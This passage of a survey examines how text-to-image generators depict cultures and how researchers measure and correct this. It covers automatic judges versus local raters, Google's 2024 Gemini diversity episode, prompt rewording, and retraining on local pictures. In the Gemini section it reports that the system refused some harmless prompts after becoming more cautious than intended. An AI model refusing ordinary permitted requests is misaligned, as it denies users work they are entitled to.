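Training a model to judge pictures improved its agreement with human raters, even when the training had nothing to do with culture. UnifiedReward's correlation with their ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from. Giving VIEScore the raters' instructions raised its correlation only from 0.30 to 0.32. Nayak and colleagues still used VIEScore to judge a separate experiment with longer prompts, so people need to confirm that experiment's result.

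*Culture in Action* tested a different set of scores on pictures of social activities. Local raters from 11 countries judged how well each picture showed the activity in their country, and the table gives each score's correlation with their judgements.

| Score | How it works | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Reward model trained on human preferences | −0.08 |
| VQAScore | Vision-language model estimates whether the picture shows the prompt | 0.14 |
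| PickScore | Reward model trained on human preferences | 0.15 |
| VIEScore | GPT-4o scores and explains | 0.35 |
| FAITH | Compares the picture's contents with a list of expected details | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Answers the same question as the raters | 0.48 |
| Another local rater | | 0.58 |

Scores that measure how well a picture matches its prompt also tended to rise as pictures became more exaggerated, while people's ratings fell. For example, an Indonesian game like rock-paper-scissors is called "elephant ant man" in English. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare picture and prompt, gave a higher score to a picture with actual elephants.

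FAITH is designed to avoid this. Language models first list the clothes, objects, actions and layout that an activity should involve, then another model lists what the picture contains. The score rises with matches and falls with unexpected or exaggerated details. With the same vision-language model, the correlation was 0.47 using this method, compared with 0.20 using a direct question. Local people accepted 90% of the expected details as correct, but the lists come from language models, so an unusual but genuine custom could count as an error.

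Agreement among AI judges is a poor substitute for checking with people. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), human raters and AI judges compared pairs of pictures by how strongly each picture expressed a value. The AI judges agreed with one another at 0.55, where 0 is chance, but the best of them agreed with the human majority at only 0.30. People found the two pictures about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, while the AI majority did so in five. The task did not measure cultural accuracy, but it shows that AI judges can share a standard that differs from people's.

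Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested what happens when a score decides which picture a user receives. For each of 300 CulturalFrames prompts, each selector chose one of three or four existing pictures. Choosing at random gave an average local rating of 0.730, and always choosing the highest-rated picture would have given 0.929. CLIP reached 0.799. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, reached only 0.770, and it picked whichever picture came first in 49% of its decisions. For a Chilean family lunch, it returned a picture rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83 depending only on the order. A larger version of the same model showed almost no order bias and reached 0.827.

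Better matches to the prompt did not mean fewer stereotypes. Raters flagged a stereotype in about 15% of their ratings of CLIP's choices, compared with 12.5% for randomly chosen pictures. With a smaller version of CLIP or the larger Qwen model, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who selects pictures this way needs to measure stereotypes separately.

### CuRe and the case of banku

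In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) looked for a score that needs neither raters nor reference photographs. They collected 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries through Wikimedia. The artefacts fall into 32 subcategories, such as dumplings, hats and bridges, under six headings: food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people.

They reason that if a generator can depict an artefact, the name alone should be enough of a prompt. If the picture changes a lot when the prompt adds what kind of thing it is, the generator probably didn't associate the name with the artefact. For example, banku is a Ghanaian dish of fermented dough that Wikimedia lists as a dumpling. The prompt "An image of banku" produced a bank, and adding "from Ghana" produced a man. Adding "a type of dumpling from Ghana" produced food, but it looked like a generic dumpling to someone from Ghana.

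To turn this into a number, software compares the pictures for "banku" with the pictures for "a dumpling". Their similarity was 0.49, whereas pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83. The software then repeats the comparison with the type included in the prompt:

change score = 0.5 + similarity with the type named − similarity with the name alone

Suppose that naming the type raises the similarity to 0.79 for banku and 0.85 for pierogi (both figures are invented). The change score is then 0.80 for banku and 0.52 for pierogi. Lower is better, since 0.5 means that the extra information made no difference.

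The weakness of this method is that the software doesn't compare the images with real banku. A generator that associated banku with dumplings and drew a Chinese one would get an excellent score. The method can therefore detect that a generator doesn't recognise a name, but it can't detect flattening and may even give it higher scores.

Rege and colleagues checked their automatic scores against 2,700 survey responses. Three people from the relevant country rated each artefact for each of three models. The table shows the correlations for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with signs reversed where a lower score is better.

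| Score | "Could be found in your country" | Likeness to real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CuRe change score | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CuRe text score | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| PickScore | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Similarity to real photographs | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The text score measures how well the picture made from the name alone matches both the name and the fuller description. The CuRe scores do about as well as PickScore and fairly close to as well as methods that use photographs, so they are useful for artefacts that few people have photographed. But all the correlations are weak, and for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 the change score had almost no relation to the ratings. In *Culture in Action*, a CuRe score had a correlation of only 0.10, although it was designed for named artefacts rather than activities.

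The survey may be more informative than the scores. On a public leaderboard where users vote for the picture they prefer, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat version 1.5 about 93% of the time. But when local people rated whether the thing pictured could be found in their country, they gave 3.5 Large 2.99 out of 5 and version 1.5 2.72. The leaderboard uses more detailed prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but its voters evidently chose pictures mostly for qualities other than cultural accuracy.

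### A reward model for cultural plausibility

In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (July 2026), Chang and Chen proposed a reward model that learns directly from local ratings. It scores pictures on cultural plausibility, meaning whether their details are broadly believable for the prompt and its setting. The model can therefore accept several versions of a wedding rather than only one.

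The training data are pairs of CulturalFrames pictures for the same prompt, one of which local raters preferred. The model gives each picture a number, and training widens the gap between the preferred picture and the other:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

For a prompt about children playing taiko drums at a Japanese festival, the picture raters preferred scored 1.14. The other, in which the sticks missed the drums, scored 0.44. The formula converts this gap of 0.70 into a 67% chance that raters prefer the first picture. During training, the model's penalty grows as the probability it gives to the raters' actual choice falls.

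The countries are the same ten as in CulturalFrames, so India is again the only one in South Asia. The new model chose the preferred picture in 83.49% of pairs, compared with 76.83% for VQAScore, 72.54% for GPT-4o and 67.96% for PickScore, the only other reward model in the comparison. Chang and Chen did not test UnifiedReward, which narrowly led on matching the prompt in the original CulturalFrames test. On one of their two measures of correlation with human scores, the new model scored only slightly higher than VQAScore, at 0.375 against 0.363.

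The new model also had the advantage of training on pictures from the same benchmark and the same four generators. GPT-Image's pictures were rated much higher than FLUX.1's, so a model that merely recognised each generator's style could rank many pairs correctly. Testing it on a generator and a country left out of training would show how much it had learned about culture. The researchers had also removed the closest pairs, about 9% of the total, which makes the test easier. Their figure for CLIPScore, 52.60%, is barely above chance and hard to reconcile with Seo's finding that CLIP chose well among the same benchmark's pictures. Some of the comparison methods may therefore have performed below their best.

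Chang and Chen used the model only to score pictures, not to tune a generator. Nobody knows whether tuning with it would improve the pictures or would raise their scores while making them worse, as happened with the reward model in the FLUX.2 experiment.

### When locals disagree, or agree on a stereotype

A reward model trained on local ratings depends on which locals gave them. In CulturalFrames, raters' agreement on how well pictures matched their prompts was only 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raters aged 45 or over gave an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.75 among those aged 18 to 24. In Chile the averages were 0.45 and 0.77, but the country had only 35 raters, with an average age of 31, so the older group was probably very small.

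Some disagreement is about how serious an error is. Two Chinese raters both said that a picture did not show real Laba porridge, a festival dish, but one gave it 0 and the other gave it 0.5. Other disagreement comes from the survey question. CuRe asked raters whether the item pictured could be found in their country, and the picture for Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume, showed a fjord. Both raters quoted in the paper noticed that there was no costume, but one gave the picture 1 out of 5 and the other gave it 5, presumably because Norway does have fjords. Averaging can reduce noise in the ratings, but it can't fix a question that raters understand differently.

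Other disagreements concern the culture itself, and averaging those ratings can favour a mistaken majority. One Indian rater criticized a picture of Sikh children in a classroom because Sikh girls "don't wear turbans". Many don't, but some do. If most Indian raters shared this belief, a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to give low scores to accurate pictures of a minority. Ratings from Sikhs would probably correct this, but CulturalFrames recruited raters by country and reports their age and gender, not their religion or caste.

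Rating images for plausibility can also reward stereotypes that locals hold about themselves. A South African rater objected that men at a ceremony in KwaZulu-Natal were not wearing animal hide, which the rater considered essential to Zulu dress. This may well be right for that ceremony, but a generator tuned on many such ratings could learn to add hide to any picture of Zulu men, including pictures of them working in an office. The prompts increase this risk because many of them describe festivals, rituals and formal manners, and few describe an ordinary day at work.

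Chang and Chen instruct their model to penalise generic stereotypes, but the ratings it learns from barely penalise them. In CulturalFrames, a picture's overall score was only weakly related to whether it was flagged as a stereotype (−0.21), but strongly related to how well it matched the prompt (0.68). Raters also saw pictures one at a time, as with the rubrics, and each of Midjourney's turbaned Indian men is plausible on his own. All of them would earn a reward for plausibility, and tuning could make them more common if raters found them easiest to recognise as Indian. To catch this repetition, raters would have to judge whole sets of pictures, and the developer would have to reward variety within each set.

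## Corrections made by instruction: Gemini in 2024 and prompt rewording

An obvious remedy for many of the faults described so far is to give the generator different instructions. A developer can instruct it to vary the people it draws, and a user or a language model can add missing details to the prompt. Rewording costs far less than retraining and works even on systems whose internals are secret. The best-known attempt to make a generator draw a wider range of people was Google's, which began in early 2024 and lasted about three weeks.

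### What went wrong with Gemini

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Complaints soon followed. Gizmodo (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with apparent refusals to draw white people. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". By February 22, Google had stopped Gemini from drawing people at all.

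A day later, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Gemini's users live all over the world, so someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned the system to show such a range, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The system had also become more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

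The first cause explains the images of Nazi soldiers, and the second probably explains the refusals. Raghavan denied that Google wanted to exclude any group, but gave no figures for how often either fault occurred. He also didn't specify whether "tuning" meant changing the image model or adding words to people's prompts, though either method would fail if it ignored context.

### Why one rule for variety fails

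Suppose a rule gives every person in a picture one of four ethnicities with equal probability. It works well for a picture of someone walking a dog. In a picture of four German soldiers in 1943, about three will have the wrong ethnicity. The rule also fails for one of Raghavan's examples, "a white veterinarian with a dog", because the user has already specified the ethnicity.

| Prompt | What the prompt or history settles | What can still vary |
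|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Almost nothing | Ethnicity, age, sex, clothes, place |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Ethnicity and job | Age, sex, place |
| German soldiers in 1943 | Uniform, sex and, almost entirely, ethnicity | Age, rank, activity |
| An Indian wedding | Country and occasion | Region, religion, caste, wealth |

Switching the rule off for historical prompts would cause other mistakes. Indian troops fought in France and Belgium under British command in 1914 and 1915, so a generator that drew only white soldiers there would leave them out. A system needs accurate information about who was present to get both cases right.

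Pictures of Indian weddings need variety in religion and region, but a rule about ethnicity might add guests from several continents while every ceremony remained Hindu and north Indian. Developers also have to decide whether to put the variety within each picture or across many pictures. DALL·E 3 put it within a single picture when it gave almost every relative at a family picnic a different ethnicity. A hundred pictures like that would have the intended mix of ethnicities overall but would show hardly any ordinary families.

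### How Google's models have drawn people since

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people about six months later, with a new model, Imagen 3. Thurrott's *Google Brings Custom Chatbots and Better Image Generation Capabilities to Gemini* quotes product manager Dave Citron saying the company had made "significant progress" with pictures of people. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* reports that paying, English-speaking users got the feature first. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, pictures of children, and gory, violent or sexual scenes. These limits mainly address deepfakes and harmful content, and wouldn't by themselves stop a generator from misrepresenting history.

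The restrictions on availability no longer apply. On its *Nano Banana 2.1* page in July 2026, Google called the model its best for images and offered image generation in every language and country where the Gemini app works. It also suggested uploading a photo to try out a hairstyle or make a retro studio portrait.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026), an outside study, tested image generators, including Google's slightly older Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 prompts about 50 American occupations. It generated ten pictures per prompt and used software to sort the faces by sex and into seven racial groups. Gemini 3 Pro drew almost equal numbers of men and women overall. Its pictures were racially varied but uneven, with an effective number of racial groups of 3.55, where 7 would mean equal shares. The test contained no historical prompts, so it can't show whether Google fixed the original mistake. A mix of races also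 doesn't rule out cultural stereotypes, as the caste audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed.

### Rewording prompts to remove stereotypes

Researchers have tried more specific instructions than "show a range". In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 short prompts, of which 34 named a nationality, 33 an occupation and 33 a quality such as "beautiful" or "rude". They generated four pictures per prompt with each of DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core, for a total of 1,200.

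GPT-4o then checked the pictures against a list of questions. The list for nationalities had 12 questions, each about whether the pictures reinforced a negative stereotype on a topic such as clothing, skin tone, food or wealth. The stereotype score is the share of questions answered yes. GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes, and the same three models generated new pictures from the rewritten prompts.

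| Type of prompt | Example | Score before | Score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | A Bangladeshi person | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupational | A manager | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjectival | A beautiful person | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

For nationalities, GPT-4o found stereotypes on about four of the 12 questions before the rewording and fewer than two afterwards. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 90 sets of pictures and agreed with GPT-4o about 88% of the time. That makes the drop more credible, but GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and scored the results. If it classifies offices as neutral and markets as stereotypical, it will write offices into the prompt and then give the pictures a better score.

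Rewording the prompt seems to have had a similar effect on pictures of Bangladesh. The original pictures often showed markets and rural settings. The rewritten prompt described a confident, smartly dressed person in a city, and the new pictures showed cityscapes, social events and corporate offices. Most Bangladeshis live in the countryside, so the rewording replaced one narrow selection with another. FLUX.1 did much the same when it turned Nigerian houses into suburban villas.

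The rewritten prompts also lost some of what the user had asked for. Many of the new pictures showed several people, although the prompt said "a person". For "a felon", the score fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the pictures seemed to match the subject less well. Barve and colleagues warn that removing every familiar cue would oversimplify cultures further, since a sushi chef in traditional dress may be accurate.

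Some stereotypes about people survived the rewording, which changed the settings more than the people. A musician was still a Black man with a guitar, but now he was playing at a public concert. Every dietitian was still a woman. "Furious" people became more racially varied but were still all male.

### What viewers expected to see

The researchers also interviewed 17 people in the United States. Participants first described or sketched what they expected from a prompt, then looked at the pictures without knowing that AI had made them. Many found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had in mind. One expected a French person to appear among narrow streets and balconies, perhaps with a small café or the Eiffel Tower.

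In 153 comparisons, participants preferred the pictures from reworded prompts 72 times and the originals 66 times, and had no clear preference in the other 15. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Some participants' views also changed during the interview. One thought the first pictures of "a beautiful person", mostly light-skinned women, matched expectations, but preferred the more varied set after seeing it.

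These answers are poor evidence of how people want their own country to be depicted. One participant, who was unsure what Bangladeshis looked like, imagined them by thinking of Indian friends. The Bangladeshi focus groups had complained that generated pictures substituted Indian culture for their own in the same way. A developer who tuned a generator to meet such expectations would be training it on how outsiders picture a country.

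### Rewording a system that already rewords

*KG-FairDiff* tests a more elaborate version of the same idea. Its software searches a hand-made collection of about 1,200 facts about common stereotypes, their opposites and cultural practices. It gives the closest matches to GPT-4o, which rewrites the prompt, and a second call to GPT-4o accepts the new prompt or sends it back. If the user has specified "a female nurse", the software keeps the nurse female. This addresses Raghavan's example of the veterinarian, but not the problem with the soldiers.

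The results depended on the generator. The effective number of racial groups rose from 1.56 to 2.82 for a Qwen model and from 3.38 to 3.92 for a fast version of Stable Diffusion. It fell from 3.55 to 3.28 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 3.73 to 3.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 3.97 to 3.52 for GPT-Image-1. (The results listed for GPT-5-image are identical to those for GPT-Image-1, so they can't count as a separate test.)

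The researchers suspect some generators' built-in diversity filters conflict with the added descriptions. Alternatively, naming a particular group in a prompt may fix a choice the generator would otherwise have varied. In either case, a correction that helps a model with little variety can make a more varied one worse. The study has no cultural test, and the researchers say its claims about culture are only indicative.

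### Adding what local people would expect

Prompts can also fail because they leave out too much. For example, "A bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" does not include the priest or the sacred fire. Nayak and colleagues had collected local people's complaints about such omissions and used them to write instructions for expanding prompts.

They took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each of their ten countries, 200 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash added to each one the kinds of detail that earlier pictures had lacked, such as cultural objects, family members, the setting and the mood. FLUX.1-dev then generated pictures from the expanded prompts. The average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10.

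Both scores came from VIEScore, the automatic judge that had followed local ratings only loosely, and no local raters judged the new pictures. The starting score is also suspicious, because a judge that gives 7.3 out of 10 to pictures from the worst prompts in the collection is lenient. That makes a rise of 1.1 hard to interpret.

The improvement is still plausible, because new pictures made from unchanged prompts had usually repeated the original faults. The original raters could settle the question by judging whether the priest and the fire were now present and looked right.

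### Kahani: a story before the picture

Indian raters judged the results of *Kahani*, a storytelling tool from Microsoft. Hamna, Sudharsan and colleagues (2024) built it from two existing models, GPT-4 Turbo for text and Stable Diffusion XL for pictures, without retraining either. One of their examples is a story about a girl called Preeti who explores an abandoned building with friends in Dalhousie, a hill town in northern India.

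The tool works in five steps. First, GPT-4 Turbo lists the cultural information in the request, such as that Dalhousie is in Himachal Pradesh and that local markets involve bargaining and street food. Second, it writes a story of up to 500 words. Third, it describes the main characters, giving Preeti a red woollen sweater to suit the cool climate. Fourth, it divides the story into four scenes and plans each one, adding details such as Himachali caps and signs in Hindi and English. Finally, it turns each plan into a prompt for Stable Diffusion XL, replacing names and local words with visual descriptions, so that "Preeti" becomes a ten-year-old girl in a red sweater.

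The researchers also gave the same story requests to ChatGPT-4 with DALL·E 3. Eighteen parents and teachers of young children, from different parts of India, each compared two pairs of illustrated stories without knowing which tool had made which. *Kahani* scored as well as or better than ChatGPT in 27 of the 36 comparisons. Participants rated its cultural elements as more accurate, and several recognised clothes and landscapes from home. They said DALL·E 3 had drawn some characters with blond hair and white skin, although the stories had Indian names and settings.

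The figure of 27 includes ties as well as wins, and it reflects ratings of the text as well as the pictures. Each total multiplies five ratings, two of them for the text, so even good work gets a low total. Five ratings of 4 out of 5 come to only 33 out of 100. Average totals ranged from 19 to 31 for *Kahani*'s five stories and from 16 to 21 for ChatGPT's. Hamna and colleagues also noticed a halo effect, in which participants who liked one version rated it higher on everything, and some couldn't explain why.

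The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added wording either. The two tools used different image models, and ChatGPT's extra instructions covered only reading level, length and the number of scenes. Asking ChatGPT for accurate local details, or giving *Kahani*'s finished prompts to DALL·E 3, might have narrowed the gap.

Participants also found mistakes that an outsider might have missed. A 500-rupee note appeared as a 5,000-rupee note, which doesn't exist, and a low-income family had a large heap of money. Other participants questioned whether mangoes grow in the coastal area where one story took place. One asked why the schoolboys were playing cricket instead of another sport. Cricket fits a single Indian story, but it becomes a new default if a tool adds it to every one.

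### Editing the same picture again and again

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested whether repeated editing makes a picture reflect a culture better, using five open image editors and six countries: China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The researchers told each editor to change a picture to represent a subject in a given country, such as a traditional house in India, then repeated the instruction on each result for a total of five edits.

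Seventeen experts then compared the starting picture with the first, third and fifth edits. Each judged only their own country, with three experts for each country except India, which had two. Their scores, which averaged image quality and cultural representation, fell sharply for most editing models. But CLIPScore rose by an average of 0.7%, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that the editing was harmless.

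The experts' scores fell by about 54% for the United States, almost the same as the 55% for Nigeria. For India, the five editors' results average to a fall of about 20%, although the paper's text gives 49.5%. If editing mainly erased non-Western cultures, the scores for American pictures should have fallen less. A general loss of image quality probably accounts for much of the decline. An automatic score for visual appeal followed the experts' scores fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.78. Reporting quality and cultural representation separately would show how much of the loss was cultural.

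Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium lost only about 3%, and the researchers recommend it where cultural accuracy matters. It also changed the pictures least, so the loss may be small because the model barely followed the instruction.

The clearest evidence of surface props comes from a different test, in which researchers asked for a whole picture in another country's "style". The editors kept the layout and poses. Qwen-Image-Edit often changed the colours or added symbols of the target country, but left local clothing, buildings and signs mostly unchanged. People usually kept their original skin tone and features when the target was an African or Asian country. Pictures for countries other than the United States often became drawings or paintings. The word "style" may have encouraged this, but American versions remained photographic. In early trials, adding the period, setting or specific features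 to the request made little difference.

In a third test, the researchers started with a plain green mannequin and asked image-editing models to add a background, local writing, food, clothes and accessories one at a time. Even with these explicit instructions, image quality declined as the edits accumulated. The writing was often gibberish, and the accessories received the lowest quality scores.

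### When added words help

Extra wording is most useful when a generator can draw something but doesn't include it unprompted, as is probably the case with the fire at a Hindu wedding. It can also help when the generator doesn't recognise a name, as when an English description of a "Chundan Vallam" finally produced boats. It does little for things a generator can't draw, such as readable Kannada, or for combinations it rarely produces even when asked. Michigan Public (2023) reports that after Midjourney first failed to draw Black African doctors treating white children, Alenichev and Peeters Grietens made their prompts more specific, but it still almost never produced the scene.

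Rewording a prompt also requires knowing which words to add. Language models can describe many common customs, but GPT-4o wrongly accepted a silk Kasavu saree, and commercial prompt revision adds stereotypes. A user from Kerala could correct the saree, but Hamna and colleagues object that this makes extra work for non-Western users, including translating local expressions into English, to get pictures that suit them. A designer in London making a brochure about Kerala might not notice the mistake.

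Developers could instead collect the knowledge in advance. They could use the conditions that groups in Tamil Nadu and Kerala agreed on for checking pictures as instructions for generating them. A mridangam needs its black disc every time, so one fixed description would be enough. Scenes of daily life need a list of alternatives, because a cricket match at a school is accurate in one picture but becomes a stereotype when repeated in a hundred. Local people would have to say which other games belong on the list and roughly how often children play them.

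## Corrections made inside the model: local data, retraining and guided sampling

Instructions can only bring out what a generator has already learned. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on an Arabic AI system for Qatar and its region, distinguishes gaps in a generator's knowledge from wrong defaults. A generator that can't draw the Museum of Islamic Art in Doha has a knowledge gap and needs pictures of the building. The default is wrong when a generator can draw a woman in a hijab but rarely does so unprompted. Researchers have tried to fix both problems by retraining models or changing how they sample. These methods require access to a model's internals, so outsiders can try them only on open models.

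### Pictures chosen by local people

In *Towards Equitable Representation in Text-to-Image Synthesis Models*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion on the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), a collection of pictures that people had selected from their own cultures. They also trained the language model GPT-3 to add cultural details to prompts. (The lead author, Zhixuan Liu, is not the Liu who led the Vienna study.) *SCoFT* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection more fully and introduces a new way of training on it.

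For each country, the researchers recruited at least five people who had lived there for five years or more. Each person supplied 20 to 30 pictures, either their own photographs or links found through Google, and captioned them. The pictures cover nine subjects, such as architecture, clothing and food, in both traditional and modern forms. There are 924 in total: 189 for China, 162 for Korea, 151 for the United States, 148 for India, 140 for Nigeria and 134 for Mexico.

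Only eight of the 148 Indian pictures show religion or festivals, and seven show utensils and tools. These are far too few to teach a generator what Onam or a mridangam looks like, although the full set might still change how it draws Indian streets and clothes in general. Earlier projects, such as Japanese Stable Diffusion, used millions of captioned pictures. Liu and colleagues object that nobody can check that many for stereotypes, and that cultures with little presence online could never supply them. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) also identifies scarce data as the obstacle to repeating the Japanese approach elsewhere.

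### Training a model against its own pictures

SCoFT stands for self-contrastive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. SCoFT uses LoRA, a common technique that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Chang and Chen also used LoRA for their cultural reward model. Training adjusts these extra weights to reduce a number called the loss, which in SCoFT combines several terms.

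The ordinary diffusion loss is the error in predicting the noise added to a captioned picture. But with about 150 pictures per country, the network could memorise each one and reproduce it whenever a prompt resembled its caption.

The memorisation loss discourages the network from treating a detailed caption, such as one about women in hanbok (traditional Korean dress), as a code for one particular photograph. The network makes one prediction from the detailed caption and another from a plainer caption of the same picture, written by a captioning program called BLIP. The loss grows with the difference between the two predictions.

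The perceptual loss compares pictures instead of noise. The model takes a local photograph with noise added, removes the noise over 20 steps and decodes the result into pixels. The loss measures how far this picture is from the original photograph, using features that reflect objects more than exact colours.

The contrastive loss adds a bad example. The original Stable Diffusion redraws each local picture from the plain caption, with a phrase such as "in Korea" added, and a map of how near or far each part of the scene is. The redrawn picture keeps the layout and poses, so it differs from the photograph mainly in how the original model depicts Korea. Training then pulls new pictures towards the photograph and away from the redrawn version:

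contrastive loss = max(0, distance to photograph − λ × distance to redrawn picture + margin)

Here λ sets how much the bad example counts, and the margin sets how large the gap must be before the loss reaches zero. As an invented example, let λ be 1 and the margin 0.2. A picture at a distance of 0.5 from the photograph and 0.3 from the redrawn version has a loss of 0.4. If training changes those distances to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is zero. The first distance in the formula is the perceptual loss, so the full method doesn't count it again:

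total loss = 0.7 × ordinary loss + 0.3 × memorisation loss + 0.1 × contrastive loss

Training took about 2.5 hours per country on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues also tried feeding the correction back through different denoising steps, and the first step worked best. They conclude that a diffusion model forms cultural content early and the finish of the picture later. This fits the evidence in *Breaking the Lock-in* that the first steps determine the layout.

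The contrastive loss treats the redrawn pictures as bad examples even when they are accurate. The program discards any that look nearly the same as the photograph. But if a contributor photographed a new block of flats and the original model drew a plausible older one, training would still push the model away from older buildings.

### What raters in five countries preferred

Liu and colleagues asked 51 people with at least five years' experience of China, India, Korea, Mexico or Nigeria to rank pictures for that country. Each set contained four pictures for the same prompt, one from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three from retrained versions, each using more of the loss terms than the last. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

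| Version | Match to prompt | Cultural representation | Least stereotypical | Least offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Ordinary and memorisation losses | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Perceptual loss added | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Contrastive loss added (full method) | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

Raters clearly preferred the retrained versions, and each added term helped. CLIPScore fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.799, as the rankings improved, so a developer relying on it would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The four columns are almost identical, though, so raters may have ranked the pictures by general preference instead of judging stereotypes separately. Ranks are also relative, so the best of four pictures can still be a stereotype.

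The results for India depended on the statistical method for combining the rankings. One method put the version without the contrastive loss first for India and the full version first in the other four countries. A second method put the full version first in all five. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first method looks for a consensus and can treat a well-informed minority as noise. That is a serious limitation for India, where such a minority may be the only raters to notice caste stereotypes.

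Retraining tended to modernise the pictures, which the researchers count as a reduction in stereotypes. They may be right, but modern pictures can be just as narrow, as the reworded prompts for Bangladesh showed.

### Larger regional collections

Later projects have mostly gone back to larger datasets. *CRAFT* (2025) describes further training of the image generator Kandinsky 3.1 on pictures of Russian, Soviet and post-Soviet culture in 17 categories. It compares example pictures from the resulting model with those from other popular models.

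The Fanar team started with a structured list of subjects, including landmarks, clothing, ceremonies and daily life, and expanded it into more than 23,000 search terms. Searches on Google Images and Flickr returned over two million pictures, of which about 480,000 passed the filters for quality and content. A language model wrote around ten captions for each. The team then used LoRA to retrain FLUX.1-schnell, an open model, trying more than 60 training configurations.

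This collection is about 500 times the size of CCUB, but local people didn't choose the pictures one by one. A search engine returns whatever photographers have put online, which may include the Western slant that *Flickr Africa* found. The Fanar team limited the number of pictures per search term so that popular subjects would not crowd out rare ones. This helps balance the subjects but doesn't change who took the photographs.

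Fanar also still revises prompts. It translates Arabic prompts into English, because its English captions are richer, and then rewrites them to add detail and enforce cultural norms. According to the report, users in the region often expect pictures to respect norms of modesty, but Pakistani participants in the 2023 focus groups objected to constant headscarves. A regional developer can replace a Western default with one that many local people would reject.

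The Indian company Fractal launched an image generator, Kalaido, in 2024. BestMediaInfo's *Fractal launches India's first text to image diffusion model, Kalaido.ai* (2024) reports that the company trained it on a public dataset of 70 million images, but doesn't say that these were Indian. According to Fractal, Kalaido can generate pictures with an Indian context from prompts in 17 Indian languages as well as English. Accepting prompts in Tamil doesn't establish that the system draws Tamil Nadu accurately. There seems to be no published test of Kalaido by Indian raters, or of any newer generator retrained mainly on Indian pictures.

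### Steering a set of pictures towards variety

Retraining on single pictures doesn't directly address the sameness that the GeoDiv audit found among pictures of each country it covered. In *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024) kept the model's weights unchanged and modified the sampling so that each new picture would differ from the ones before it.

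They measured variety with the Vendi Score. Like a Hill number, it gives an effective number of different items, but nobody has to sort the pictures into kinds first. Software scores how alike each pair of pictures is, with 1 meaning identical, and arranges the scores in a square table. It divides every entry by the number of pictures and calculates the table's eigenvalues, numbers that add up to 1 and show how evenly the set spreads over independent directions of difference. The score is then:

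Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Here λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn, and Σ means adding up the results. If all the pictures are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If ten pictures have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 0.1 and the score is 10. For two pictures with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. At a similarity of 0.2, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 1.96.

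The program stores each finished picture in a memory bank. While drawing the next one, it stops at every fifth denoising step, estimates what the finished picture will look like, and works out which small change would raise the Vendi Score of the whole bank. It then nudges the picture in that direction. On its own, this produced odd shapes and colours, and sometimes a sudden black-and-white photograph. The researchers therefore added a second nudge, which keeps the picture close to a few real photographs of the same object:

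direction = towards the prompt + α × (away from earlier pictures) + β × (towards real photographs)

Most of their experiments used α = 1, β = 2 and two photographs per object. They tested an open latent diffusion model with prompts like "car in Africa" and compared the results with GeoDE and DollarStreet, the photograph collections from *DIG In*. Their main measure, F1, combines realism (how many generated pictures resemble real ones) with variety (how many real pictures have a generated one resembling them), and is low if either is low. The table gives Askari Hemmat and colleagues' scores on GeoDE for whichever region scored worst.

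| Method | Realism | Variety | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.273 | 0.395 | 0.322 |
| Away from earlier pictures only | 0.307 | 0.424 | 0.356 |
| Towards real photographs only | 0.409 | 0.447 | 0.427 |
| Both | 0.417 | 0.476 | 0.444 |
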